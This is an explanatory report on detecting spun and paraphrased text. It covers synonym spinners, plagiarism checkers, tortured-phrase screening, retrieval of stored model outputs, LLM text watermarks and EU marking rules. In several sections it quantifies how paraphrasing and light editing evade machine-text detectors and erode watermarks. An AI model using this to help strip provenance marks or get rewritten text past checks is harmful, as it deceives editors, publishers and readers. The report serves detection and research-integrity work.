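Rewriting can leave traces in a text, whether a person or a machine wrote the original. Software that looks for these traces has a different purpose from a machine-text detector, which is meant to identify the author. It can find spun copies fairly easily when it has a second version of the text for comparison, but with only one text it must recognise the marks of a particular kind of tool.

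### Comparing the words a spinner cannot change

Zhang and colleagues built a program called DSpin that uses a spinner's own synonym dictionary to find spun copies. A spinner can replace only the words and phrases that have an entry in the dictionary. The rest, which the researchers call immutables, should be the same in every version of an article. DSpin compares two articles in four steps:

1. It looks up each word of both articles in the dictionary. If a word has no entry, it tries the word together with up to five of the words after it, in case the dictionary lists the phrase.
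2. It sets aside everything that has an entry and keeps the rest as the article's immutables.
3. It numbers repeated words, so that a second "the" counts as a separate item.
4. It calculates the Jaccard coefficient of the two sets: the number of immutables they share, divided by the number of different immutables in both together.

In the Westerby sentence, the dictionary had entries for "voted", "close", "bridge", "while" and "damaged". The other 15 words, counting "the" twice, are immutables. The spun version ("The council decided on Monday to shut the Tarn Street crossing…") keeps all 15. If its five new words are also in the dictionary, DSpin leaves them out of the comparison and the score is 15/15.

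An unrelated sentence gives a much lower score:

> The museum opened on Friday to show the Harrow Lane mosaic for two months before builders restore its west wing.

If the dictionary has entries for "opened", "show", "before", "builders" and "restore", this sentence also has 15 immutables, but it shares only six with the original: "the" twice, "on", "to", "for" and "its". The table also includes the language-model paraphrase of the Westerby sentence, assuming that none of the paraphrase's new words is in the dictionary.

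| Compared with the original | Four-word shingles | Immutables |
|---|---|---|
| Spun version | 0.00 | 15/15 = 1.00 |
| Paraphrase | 0.00 | 11/23 = 0.48 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.00 | 6/24 = 0.25 |

The paraphrase scores well below the spun version because a paraphraser can drop or replace any word, whether or not a spinner's dictionary lists it. Zhang and colleagues did not test DSpin on paraphrases.

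DSpin has proportionally fewer immutables to use in real articles than in this sentence. Immutables made up an average of 6% of the words in the web pages the researchers collected, so a 500-word article would have about 30. DSpin skips articles with fewer than two immutables and pages with fewer than 50 words.

The researchers first tried the method on the mobile-advertising article they had spun with 16 combinations of settings. The average similarity between spun versions ranged from 74.9% to 97.7%, compared with 27.8% for unrelated articles. If these averages include each article's match with itself, as the shingle scores may have done, the true figures are about 69% for the most heavily spun versions and 10% for unrelated articles, which is still a wide gap.

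Even lightly spun versions scored below 100% because spinners can replace whole phrases. If the dictionary lists both "take" and "take into account", DSpin sets aside only "take" and treats "into" and "account" as immutables. A spinner that replaces the whole phrase with "consider" removes both of these immutables.

In a larger test, Zhang and colleagues took 25 articles from online directories and five from Google News, and spun each one 20 times. DSpin matched all 600 versions to the right source. The spinner tried to replace one word in three, as its tutorial advised, and heavier spinning is harder to detect. DSpin counts two articles as a match if they score at least 75%. The most heavily spun versions in the first experiment averaged slightly less than that, so DSpin would probably miss many pairs spun that heavily.

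For matching pairs, DSpin then checks the words it had set aside. Two words count as the same if one is a synonym of the other, or a synonym of a synonym. By this measure, spun versions scored 77 to 93% and unrelated articles 59.4%. The researchers set the threshold at 70%. They use this check only for confirmation because it takes much more computing.

To look for false positives, they ran DSpin on two large collections of web pages and read one pair from each of 198 groups of matching pages. They found no unrelated pairs, which suggests a false-positive rate below about 1.5%. But of the 157 pairs they break down, 41 were near-identical copies with a different title or footer. A match is good evidence that two pages share a source, but it does not prove that anyone used a spinner.

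DSpin needs both the spinner's dictionary and a second version of the article. The Best Spinner puts its dictionary on the user's computer, but a service that makes the substitutions on its own server does not. Zhang and colleagues suggest spinning many texts with such a service and noting which words never change, but they did not test this and ran their controlled experiments on only one spinner. A search engine already has millions of pages to compare, but an editor with one suspicious article would first have to find its source.

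### What plagiarism checkers find after spinning

A plagiarism checker also compares a text with stored documents, but it doesn't use a spinner's dictionary. Wahle and colleagues tested two checkers, Turnitin and PlagScan, on documents assembled from Wikipedia, research preprints and student theses. They submitted each document unaltered, after spinning with SpinBot, and after spinning with SpinnerChief at two settings. The table gives the average percentage of the text that each checker reported as matching a source.

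| Version | Turnitin, Wikipedia | Turnitin, preprints | PlagScan, Wikipedia | PlagScan, preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.7 | 84.0 | 65.0 | 44.6 |
| SpinnerChief, default | 74.5 | 58.5 | 19.1 | 9.2 |
| SpinnerChief, heavier | 50.1 | 38.8 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| SpinBot | 30.2 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

PlagScan detected almost none of the copied text after SpinBot had rewritten it. Turnitin still matched 30.2% of the spun Wikipedia text, which might be enough to make a teacher look more closely, especially since the checkers usually identified the right source. The 7% match on preprints would be easy to dismiss. Some of the reported matches were accidental, so the true figures are slightly lower.

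The thesis results are weak evidence about spinning, because Turnitin matched only 5.4% even of the unaltered theses. It had apparently not indexed most of them.

SpinBot hid more than SpinnerChief's heavier setting did, although the two tools replace a similar share of words. The spacing of the swaps may explain this, since evenly spaced swaps break more four-word runs than the same number of swaps close together.

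### Recognising spun text without its source

Wahle and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise spun text without a source to compare it with. They ran 4,012 high-quality Wikipedia articles through SpinBot to build a training set of 200,767 paragraphs, about half original and half spun. They then tested the classifiers on new paragraphs from Wikipedia, preprints and theses. SpinnerChief's output appeared only in the tests, so the results on it show how well the classifiers handle a tool they weren't trained on.

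The best of them overall was Longformer, a language model designed for long texts. The table gives its F1 scores as percentages.

| Source of the text | SpinBot | SpinnerChief, heavier | SpinnerChief, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints | 99.4 | 78.3 | 76.4 |
| Student theses | 99.8 | 74.8 | 70.2 |
| Wikipedia | 99.9 | 67.1 | 63.0 |

Longformer recognised text spun by SpinBot almost perfectly but did much worse on text spun by SpinnerChief. The number of replaced words can't explain most of this gap, because SpinnerChief's heavier setting replaces about as many as SpinBot does. Longformer had probably learned the substitutions SpinBot makes most often, as well as some more general signs of spinning. Other models transferred even less well. BERT, for example, scored 99.9% on Wikipedia text spun by SpinBot and 43.0% on text spun by SpinnerChief at its default setting.

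The BERT result also shows that these scores aren't accuracy figures, although the paper compares them directly with human readers' accuracy. The two Wikipedia tests contain the same number of original paragraphs, presumably the same ones, and BERT must have labelled nearly all of them correctly to score 99.9% in the first test. They make up about half of the second test, so BERT's accuracy there could hardly have been below 50%. The scores are probably F1 for the spun paragraphs alone. If so, Longformer caught between 46% and 65% of SpinnerChief's paragraphs and wrongly flagged very few originals, which is more useful than an F1 of 63% might suggest.

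The classifiers recognised heavier spinning more easily. Longformer's score was two to five points higher at SpinnerChief's heavier setting than at its default, while Turnitin's matches on Wikipedia text fell from 74.5% to 50.1%. Someone who swaps more words to get past a plagiarism checker is therefore easier to catch with a classifier, and a school or publisher could use both tools.

Neither works well on some lightly spun text. In one student's thesis from the test, SpinnerChief changed "Most of activities are carried out internally using internal resources" to "The majority of activities are carried out internally making use of internal resources", which also corrected the grammar. Turnitin and PlagScan both reported a 0% match for the paragraph, and Longformer gave it a score of 64%, not far above an even chance.

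People found the task difficult too. In an earlier study, 73 participants judged whether texts had been through SpinBot, with an average accuracy of 78.4%. Wahle and colleagues asked 32 people from the academic integrity community to judge ten Wikipedia excerpts, six of them altered by SpinnerChief. Their average accuracy was 65.6%, and individual results ranged from 20% to 100%. Some noticed oddities such as lowercase letters in acronyms. All 32 knew that some excerpts might be altered, so a teacher or editor who isn't looking for spun text would probably notice less.

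If Longformer's scores are F1 for spun paragraphs, its accuracy on Wikipedia text spun with SpinnerChief was about 73 to 75%, somewhat above the human average. Both detectors and people found language-model paraphrases harder to recognise. In their later study of T5 and GPT-3, Wahle and colleagues reported an F1 of 66% for the best detector, and people did little better than guessing.

### Tortured phrases

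A specialist can sometimes recognise spun text from one tortured phrase, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Cabanac and colleagues noticed strings of synonyms in place of some established terms in recent computer science papers. "Signal to noise" had become "flag to clamor", "random forest" had become "irregular timberland", and "ant colony", the name of a search method, had become "subterranean insect province".

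Rewriting tools can leave "tortured phrases" in a text, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov found the first few by chance, then searched for other papers containing the same phrases and read those papers to find more. In May 2021 they entered 30 phrases into Dimensions, a search engine for academic papers, and the journal with the most matching articles was *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. They estimated that it had accepted about 500 questionable articles.

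The phrases are good evidence because a researcher is unlikely to invent a new name for a familiar concept while citing papers that use the usual one. Cabanac and colleagues first suspected automatic translation or text generation by language models, then found that SpinBot could reproduce the phrases.

The journal had other problems. The median time from submission to acceptance fell from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. In individual papers, the researchers found references to papers that did not exist and images taken from other publications without acknowledgement. One paper's rewritten abstract expanded "CNN" (convolutional neural network) as "Cable News Network".

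### Screening by phrase list

The same researchers now run the Problematic Paper Screener, a public website that searches published research for these phrases. It checks 130 million papers every week, according to The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025). The search queries in its list are called fingerprints. The simplest fingerprints are exact phrases. Others require both the odd phrase and the correct term in the same paper, such as "profound learning" and "deep learning", or allow the words of the phrase to be a few words apart.

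The Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* contains an undated copy of the list, with 6,545 tortured phrases. The copy is probably old, since other sources give totals of more than 7,000 in May 2025 and more than 8,000 in February 2026. The list also shows how many papers each query retrieves.

| Phrase | Expected term | Papers retrieved |
|---|---|---|
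| "brain organization" | neural network | 25,353 |
| "malignant growth", with "cancer" | cancer | 19,626 |
| "huge information" | big data | 7,961 |
| "K-closest neighbors" | K-nearest neighbors | 4,521 |
| "profound learning", with "deep learning" | deep learning | 3,517 |

These counts may include papers that were never spun, because a neuroscientist can write about "brain organization" and a doctor about a "malignant growth" without using a spinner. Someone has to read each matching paper to check it. Cabanac (2022) reported that users had judged 744 of the 2,088 papers on the screener's public list to be problematic and had not yet assessed the other 1,344. That list also included computer-generated nonsense papers.

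The search also produces errors. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues compared the screener with a program that searches the full text of articles directly, using articles from the publisher Hindawi dated 2020 to 2022. The new program flagged 2,455 articles, including 58% of those the screener had flagged. Of the first 200 results they checked, 48 were false positives, caused by faults in the database's index and in the screener's queries. The check was still under way, and those 200 were not a random sample. It also tested only whether a listed phrase was in the article, not whether the author had copied anything.

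The screener covers only published papers, but publishers can use its list to check manuscripts. Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* names IEEE, Elsevier, PLOS, Sage and Wiley among the publishers that use it to check manuscripts or published articles. Springer Nature announced its own tool, based on the list, in *Springer Nature expands its portfolio of research integrity tools to detect non-standard phrases* (2025). The publisher withdraws a submission if the tool finds "a number of" such phrases, but the announcement doesn't specify how many.

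Publishers are still retracting older papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reported in October that IOP Publishing had retracted nearly 100 conference papers after someone flagged them for tortured phrases. In one, "smart grids" and "smart homes" had become "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes".

A phrase list is of little use against language-model paraphrasers. In 2025 Sage retracted a paper on detecting coronary artery plaques that called heart failure "cardiovascular breakdown". The publisher wrote in its retraction notice that tortured phrases can indicate the use of a large language model. Cabanac objected that he could reproduce such phrases with SpinBot but not with language models, and Sage corrected the notice in January 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer than LLMs*. He also warned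 that language models might start to use the phrases if enough papers containing them are published.

The list is public too, so a careful plagiarist could search a spun manuscript for known phrases and correct them before submitting it. Cabanac and colleagues expected any screening to start this kind of arms race.

### Detectors trained on humanized text

Humanizers and paraphrasers produce fewer odd phrases than spinners, so developers have to look for subtler patterns. Baidya and colleagues suggested that these may come from the rewriting model itself, after finding that light rewriting made machine text easier to detect. Heavy rewriting moved the texts' scores towards the uncertain middle of the scale, but not clearly into the range of human writing.

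Masrour and colleagues trained a detector on humanized text. They report that it also recognised machine text from humanizers absent from its training data, with few false positives, and that it withstood a humanizer they had trained specifically to fool it. Their employer has a commercial interest in detection, so an independent test would carry more weight. The detector is also designed to find humanized machine-written text, so it wouldn't necessarily flag a human-written news story that a spam site had put through a paraphraser.

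Results from other researchers are less encouraging. In the *Triospect* test, training on machine-reworded text gave the detector ImBD little advantage at a strict threshold. Longformer's lower scores on SpinnerChief than on SpinBot also show that a near-perfect result on one tool does not guarantee a good result on another. A buyer should therefore ask for results on tools that the developer did not use in training, and for the false-positive rate on the kind of text the buyer needs to check.

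Experienced readers may cope better with unfamiliar tools. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025) reports that humanized articles did not fool these people when they judged as a group, while many automatic detectors did considerably worse on them. The humanizer was a language model that wrote new articles in a way meant to avoid signs of AI writing. Commercial tools that rewrite a finished text might leave different clues.

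### Honest users leave the same traces

The main objection to all these methods is that signs of rewriting do not prove that a text is false or that its author was dishonest. Many people use paraphrasers to correct their English, and others write in their first language and have software translate the result. Even a perfect detector would not solve this problem. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 authors use a paraphraser to hide copying and 150 use one to improve their English. The detector would flag all 200, and an editor who assumed that every flagged author had cheated would be wrong three times out of four.

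Cabanac and colleagues' data show how translation can set off a detector. They ran abstracts through a program built to recognise GPT-2 text and counted those that scored 0.9 or higher, a score indicating that the text was very likely machine-written.

| Abstracts | Number tested | Scoring 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Applied mathematics journals | 50 | 0% |
| The same abstracts, translated to Chinese and back | 50 | 20% |
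| Chinese journal, translated to English | 50 | 36% |
| Elsevier articles published in 2021 | 139,236 | 3% |
| Quickly accepted articles in *Microprocessors and Microsystems* | 389 | 81% |

The program is old and the translated samples are small, but the first two rows contain the same research before and after translation. The high rate for *Microprocessors and Microsystems* was a good reason to investigate the journal. A high score for a single abstract would be much weaker evidence, because an honest author's translated abstract could easily get the same score.

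Imperfect English that no software had reworded caused few false positives in Wahle and colleagues' study. The theses came from students who had learned English as a foreign language. Longformer's score of 99.8% in the SpinBot test means it wrongly flagged at most 17 of the students' 5,226 original paragraphs, or 0.3%. But neither that study nor the work on tortured phrases measured how often a detector flags honest people who used a paraphraser to correct their writing.

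In The Transmitter's *Publisher retracts autism paper after spotting tortured phrases*, Cabanac accepts that one awkward phrase could be a coincidence or a sign of weak English, but says that the retracted paper had 25. Some substitutions are also hard to explain as a learner's mistake, such as amino "corrosive" for amino acid. Authors who defend their phrases sometimes say that the replacements help avoid "unintentional plagiarism", which comes close to admitting that they changed the wording to get past a plagiarism checker.

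He also argues that readers should not trust a paper with such errors, even if its author meant no harm. The retracted plaque paper claimed that "treatment of weakness" would reduce "dreariness and mortality", presumably for anaemia and morbidity. Whoever ran the text through a spinner had not checked the result. This argument works well for a scientific paper, whose authors are responsible for every statement in it, but less well for a news story copied by a spam site, because the reporter had no part in the rewriting.

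## Evidence that rewording does not remove

A rewriting tool changes an article's words, but it can't alter the council minutes behind the story, the website that publishes it or the copies that a chatbot company has kept. Rewriting should therefore weaken defences that use such evidence less than it weakens classifiers that use only the text. A watermark, which is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words, is a partial exception because rewriting can erode it.

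| Defence | What it stores or checks | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A company's saved model outputs | Did this company's model produce the text, or an earlier version of it? |
| Watermark | A hidden pattern in word choice | Did this company's model choose many of these words? |
| Claim checking | The article's claims, against outside evidence | Is the article false? |
| Source and spread | Site ownership, links, posting times and sharing | Does it come from people who copy or invent news? |

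As Perrone and Romano point out, retrieval and watermarking need the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Anyone can check claims or look up who owns a website, though only a platform can see most sharing data.

### Searching a company's stored outputs

A company that runs a language model can save everything the model writes and search the collection when someone asks about a text. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed this after their own paraphraser, DIPPER, had got machine text past several detectors. The company converts each stored output yᵢ into a vector, does the same with the text in question, y, and takes the highest cosine similarity as the score:

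score(y) = max over i of cos(y, yᵢ)

An unaltered output scores 1 because it matches its own stored copy. A paraphrase scores lower, so the company has to set a threshold for what counts as a match. A lower threshold catches heavier rewrites but also flags more human texts that happen to resemble a stored one.

The researchers tried two search methods, one using embeddings and the other using BM25, a standard formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. The table shows the percentage of GPT-2's answers to questions that each method caught at a 1% false-positive rate, with 3,000 stored outputs. The last column is for the heaviest paraphrasing in the test.

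| Method | Unaltered | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with BM25 | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| Retrieval with embeddings | 100.0 | 87.7 |
| Watermark | 100.0 | 55.8 |
| OpenAI's text classifier | 59.2 | 32.7 |
| DetectGPT | 74.9 | 7.6 |

The word-based search did better than the embedding-based one, which suggests that the paraphrases kept many distinctive words. The paraphrase of the Westerby sentence, for example, took most of its words from the original. Retrieval may therefore depend as much on the words that paraphrasers leave unchanged as on any measure of meaning.

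A harder test used up to 15 million stored outputs. With one million, the search detected 98.3% of paraphrased book passages and 90.0% of paraphrased Wikipedia passages. With 15 million, those rates fell to 97.3% and 80.4%. A larger collection contains more chance matches for human writing, so the company has to raise the threshold to keep false positives at 1%. Fifteen million is also small for a popular service, which Krishna and colleagues say may answer millions of requests a day.

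Short texts are hard to match. In a collection of two million outputs, the search found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 tokens. Its detection rate rose with text length and levelled off at around 50 tokens.

Some researchers had argued that detection must become little better than guessing as machine text becomes more like human text. Krishna and colleagues reply that this argument doesn't apply to retrieval, which searches for a stored copy of the text and works equally well however human the text looks. That seems right, but retrieval has a different problem with news. Many reporters cover the same vote, with the same names, dates and figures, so an honest report could closely resemble a chatbot's stored summary of the council minutes.

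The stored text can make the victim of copying look guilty. Suppose a spam site has a chatbot reword the Westerby reporter's account. The chatbot company stores the rewrite, and the reporter's own article would match it because the search is designed to match texts despite differences in wording. A publication date could show which came first, which can't be determined from the similarity score.

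Storage is a smaller obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's outputs would take up five terabytes a month, and that one search on that scale would take 130 seconds on a laptop. They were more concerned about privacy, since even a yes-or-no answer can reveal something about what the model wrote for other people. Retrieval also doesn't work for models that people download and run themselves, because no company sees the output.

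A later survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), describes a less favourable test, in which repeated paraphrasing reduced retrieval's detection accuracy by 75%. The survey adds that nobody knew whether the search had missed good paraphrases or the rewriting had destroyed the original meaning. If the meaning was lost, finding no match was the correct result.

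### Counting a watermark

A watermark doesn't require anyone to store the text. In the simplest kind, a secret key and the preceding token determine how the model's vocabulary is split into a "green" list and a "red" list at each step. The model slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before choosing the next token. After "to", for instance, the green list might include "shut" but not "close", so the model would write "voted to shut the bridge" a little more often than it otherwise would. A reader wouldn't notice, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

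Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, give the test. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones by chance. The detector measures how far the actual number g is above that, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and a marked text of 200 tokens has 100 green ones where chance would give 50. The standard deviation is 6.1, so z is 8.2. Unmarked text exceeds a z of 2.33 about once in 100 times and 4.26 about once in 100,000, so a text that scores 8.2 is almost certainly marked.

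Now a paraphraser without a watermark rewrites the text. Each count depends on a pair of neighbouring tokens, so changing one word normally changes two pairs, just as it changes up to four of the four-word shingles in a plagiarism checker. A new pair still has a one-in-four chance of being green. If a fifth of the pairs survive and half of those are green, the share of green tokens is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.30. The table shows what the detector would find in rewritten texts of different lengths.

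| Text | Tokens | Green by chance | Green found | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 50 | 100 | 8.2 |
| Paraphrased | 200 | 50 | 60 | 1.6 |
| Paraphrased | 800 | 200 | 240 | 3.3 |
| Paraphrased | 1,600 | 400 | 480 | 4.6 |

The paraphrase has diluted the mark without erasing it. At 200 tokens, the surplus of green tokens could easily be chance, but the same surplus over 1,600 tokens could not. Kirchenbauer and colleagues derive the length needed to reach a given z when green tokens are more common than chance by a proportion ε:

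T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

In this example ε is 0.2, so the detector needs about 407 tokens to reach 2.33. If the paraphraser halved the surplus again, the detector would need four times as many, or about 1,630. The conclusion that a slight surplus will always show up in a long enough text is correct, but a news brief may be too short for it to show.

SynthID-Text is a Google watermarking method that several services now use. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that it draws several candidate tokens according to the model's own probabilities and gives each a number calculated from the key and the preceding tokens. A knockout tournament then selects one candidate, with the higher number winning each round. A detector recalculates the numbers for a finished text, and their average will be unusually high if the watermark is present. In one configuration,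 the watermark leaves the probability of any single response unchanged, because the key replaces only the random numbers that would otherwise have decided the choice.

Both methods work only where the model has a choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton's most famous work, "Principia…", where only "Mathematica" can follow. Names, figures and quotations in a news report leave equally little choice, so a report will probably carry a weaker mark than an opinion column of the same length. Computer code is an extreme case. When Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on two open models, detection on code was close to chance.

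### How much of the mark survives

Published results follow the pattern of the worked example. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests, the AUROC was above 0.999 on unaltered text. After paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 or DIPPER, it stayed above 0.85 for texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts of 600. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss texts at a strict threshold. Krishna and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate at 1% and had GPT-2 continue Wikipedia passages for 300 tokens. They detected the watermark in all the unaltered texts, in 97.1% after the lightest paraphrasing and in 57.2% after the heaviest.

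Volunteers who rewrote watermarked text by hand to remove the watermark weakened it more than the paraphrasing programs did. Kirchenbauer and colleagues could still detect it after 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. That is about 600 words, which is longer than many news stories. Paraphrasing programs also remove evidence by shortening a text, and GPT-3.5 sometimes cut long texts by more than half.

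Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found the watermark more robust than retrieval, which seems to contradict Krishna and colleagues' table. Text length probably explains much of the disagreement. Every additional token gives a watermark detector more evidence, but a longer paraphrase doesn't necessarily resemble its stored original more closely. Retrieval had a large lead at 300 tokens, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues report that it did poorly on longer texts after rewriting.

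*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes another early method, which used a secret sequence of random numbers instead of stored word lists to choose the tokens and later aligned the text with that sequence. For two models, 35 tokens were enough for detection at the 1% significance level even after random edits to 40 to 50% of the tokens. For Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, only about a quarter of the answers, which had a median length of around 100 tokens, were detectable at that level, and some automated paraphrasing weakened the watermark further. Alpaca is the better guide to chatbots because its answers, like theirs, are more predictable and leave less room for a watermark.

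OpenAI has also tested textGrain, a watermark it uses commercially. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the tests, which aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%. On unaltered text about psychology, the detector missed the watermark in roughly one in five passages of 200 tokens and one in twenty of 400 tokens. Detection was "substantially lower" in mathematics. After a quarter of the words were changed, the detection rate fell to 17%.

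That is a steep loss for so little editing, which a synonym spinner can easily do. In the worked example, replacing every fourth token would leave half the pairs intact and a z of 4.1, still well above the 1% threshold. The difference may be partly because textGrain starts with a weaker signal. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), textGrain deliberately limits how much of the model's randomness the watermark takes over, which makes repeated answers less alike but the watermark harder to detect.

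Researchers are also trying to tie the watermark to meaning. *PASA* (2026) describes a watermark based on embeddings, so the signal can remain when a word is replaced by one with a similar meaning. Its AUROC was above 0.95 with 50 tokens, and nearly all watermarked text was detected by 300 tokens at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures show the effect of text length and are not survival rates after paraphrasing.

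### Which services mark their text

By late 2026, three of the largest chatbot companies had introduced text watermarks, under different terms. Google has used SynthID-Text in its consumer Gemini products since 2024, according to Nemecek and colleagues.

Anthropic uses a version of the same method. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 supported models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, and says the mark applies worldwide, including through other companies' cloud services. The mark may be unreliable under some settings for six older models.

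OpenAI announced its watermarking plans on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Rijo reports that the company would begin watermarking eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. ChatGPT text from outside the EU may therefore have no watermark. Customers who build on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

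A newsroom may not be able to check for the marks. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to eligible organisations, including news media, fact-checkers and researchers, while OpenAI decides case by case which researchers and expert organisations may use its detector. Each detector recognises only its owner's key, so text that tests negative on one may still carry the other company's mark. A negative result from both does not show that a person wrote the text. Anthropic lists heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation and short length among the reasons its detector might find no mark.

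A positive result also needs careful interpretation, because the watermark reflects who chose the words. Claude's translation of a human article will carry a watermark, since Claude picks every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to clean up their own releases could watermark them too. Anthropic thinks light proofreading may change too little of the text for the watermark to be detected.

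Watermarks could help against stolen news. Text-only detectors missed most of the reworded human articles in Perrone and Romano's benchmark. If a spam site had reworded such an article with a watermarked model, the result would contain the watermark, because the model chose most of the final words. But a watermark detector couldn't distinguish the spam site from a translator with permission, and a synonym spinner that uses no language model leaves no watermark.

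Outsiders can check few of the companies' claims about their watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues found that anyone can check that Claude's text contains no hidden characters, but not how well its watermark survives editing or whether it could identify users. A company that gave each customer a different key could trace a text by seeing which key matched. Anthropic says its watermark carries no identifying information, and the published SynthID-Text method includes none, but no external test can rule out separate keys.

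### What the EU now requires

The companies introduced most of these marks because of Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. It requires the makers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, and older ones had until 2 December. Both dates have passed. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026).

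The Act doesn't specifically require a watermark. A voluntary Code of Practice, which about 190 organisations had signed by August, accepts watermarking as one technique and commits its signatories to providing detectors. Meta and Microsoft have signed it, but a signature alone doesn't show that a particular product already marks its text.

Very short text is also exempt. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, gave the threshold as 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Headlines, most social media posts and many news briefs are shorter than that. The Act also exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's text or its meaning. It is unclear how far this exemption covers paraphrasers, since they are supposed to preserve meaning.

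According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, publishers have a separate duty to clearly label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text on matters of public interest. The Act makes an exception where a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Neither duty requires the text to be true, so a false article can comply with both.

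### Checking what the article claims

A claim checker directly tests whether an article's statements are true. It extracts each statement, searches for evidence, and judges whether the evidence supports the statement, contradicts it or is insufficient to decide. The Westerby blogger claims that inspectors hid signs of imminent collapse. A spinner might change this to "concealed indications of looming collapse", but a published inspection report that described the cracks would contradict both versions.

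Rewording can still disrupt the search for evidence. If a spinner turns "Tarn Street bridge" into "Tarn Street viaduct", the search may find no record of a viaduct, and the checker would have to leave the claim unresolved. Embedding models tend to overlook negation. This does little harm in a search, because a claim and its denial should lead to the same document, but it would reverse the verdict in the final comparison. An entailment model, the kind that could detect errors inserted in radiology reports, is better suited to that comparison.

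Schuster and colleagues' test with two volunteers suggested that evidence also helps people. Neither that test nor the radiology one used reworded claims, so they support checking claims against evidence but don't show how much less accurate a checker becomes when a spinner or paraphraser rewords them.

A claim checker assesses the version it receives. If a humanizer changed the bridge closure from eleven weeks to eleven months, the checker should label the article false, even though the reporter's original was accurate. It would pass an accurate spun copy, because copying a claim doesn't make it false. It can do little with a new allegation before reliable records exist, which is when false stories often spread.

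### Who publishes it, and how it spreads

Rewording an article doesn't change who owns the website, when the article went up or which pages it links to. A search spammer can reword the Westerby report a thousand times, but every copy has to link to the site it promotes. If forty seemingly unrelated blogs publish versions of it within an hour and all link to the same shop, that is good reason to suspect copying, even if no two versions share four consecutive words. The German spam pages built from stock sentences had a similar weakness because a handful of machines served them all.

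Publishing records can be just as useful in other fields. One warning sign at *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, the journal with the most tortured phrases, was how quickly it had begun to accept papers, a change that rewording the papers could not have hidden.

These signals are hard to compare fairly with text alone because many fake-news collections label articles by outlet. In the collection that Verma examined, a rule that looked only for the name of the news agency Reuters would be right about 99.6% of the time. It would match or beat most text classifiers without assessing any claims, but it would misclassify true stories from other publishers. A source signal may therefore score well only because the researchers used the outlet to assign the labels.

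Even a reliable reputation applies to the publisher, not to the individual article. An untrustworthy site can carry a stolen but accurate report, and a good newspaper can make a mistake. Sharing behaviour is also unavailable as evidence until people have shared the article. A platform that waits to see whether the same group of accounts always promotes a site's stories will have better evidence than the text provides, but some readers will already have seen the story.

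## Rewritten news and spun text found in use

In laboratory tests, researchers usually rewrite text to fool a detector. People who rewrite articles for real websites have other aims, which investigators have mostly had to infer from links, advertisements and chatbot messages left in the text by mistake. The aims investigators report most often are to raise search rankings and to add a political slant.

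### Spun pages on 797 wikis

Zhang and colleagues measured how common spinning was on wikis, websites that visitors can edit. To find wikis that spammers were using, they paid a freelancer who promised more than 15,000 "legitimate" links. The freelancer gave them a list of spam pages on 797 wikis. In December 2012 they collected new pages from these wikis every hour, then analysed the first collection of each day, about 1.2 million pages. They discarded pages that were empty, very short, crowded with links or not in English, which left 632,966.

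The paper's program, DSpin, matches articles by the words a spinner can't replace. It identified 225,070 of these pages as spun. The paper gives this as 52% in one place and 36% in another, because only the second total includes exact duplicates.

| Pages | Number | Share of all 632,966 | Share without exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | 205,085 | 32.4% | – |
| Spun | 225,070 | 35.6% | 52.6% |
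| Other | 202,811 | 32.0% | 47.4% |

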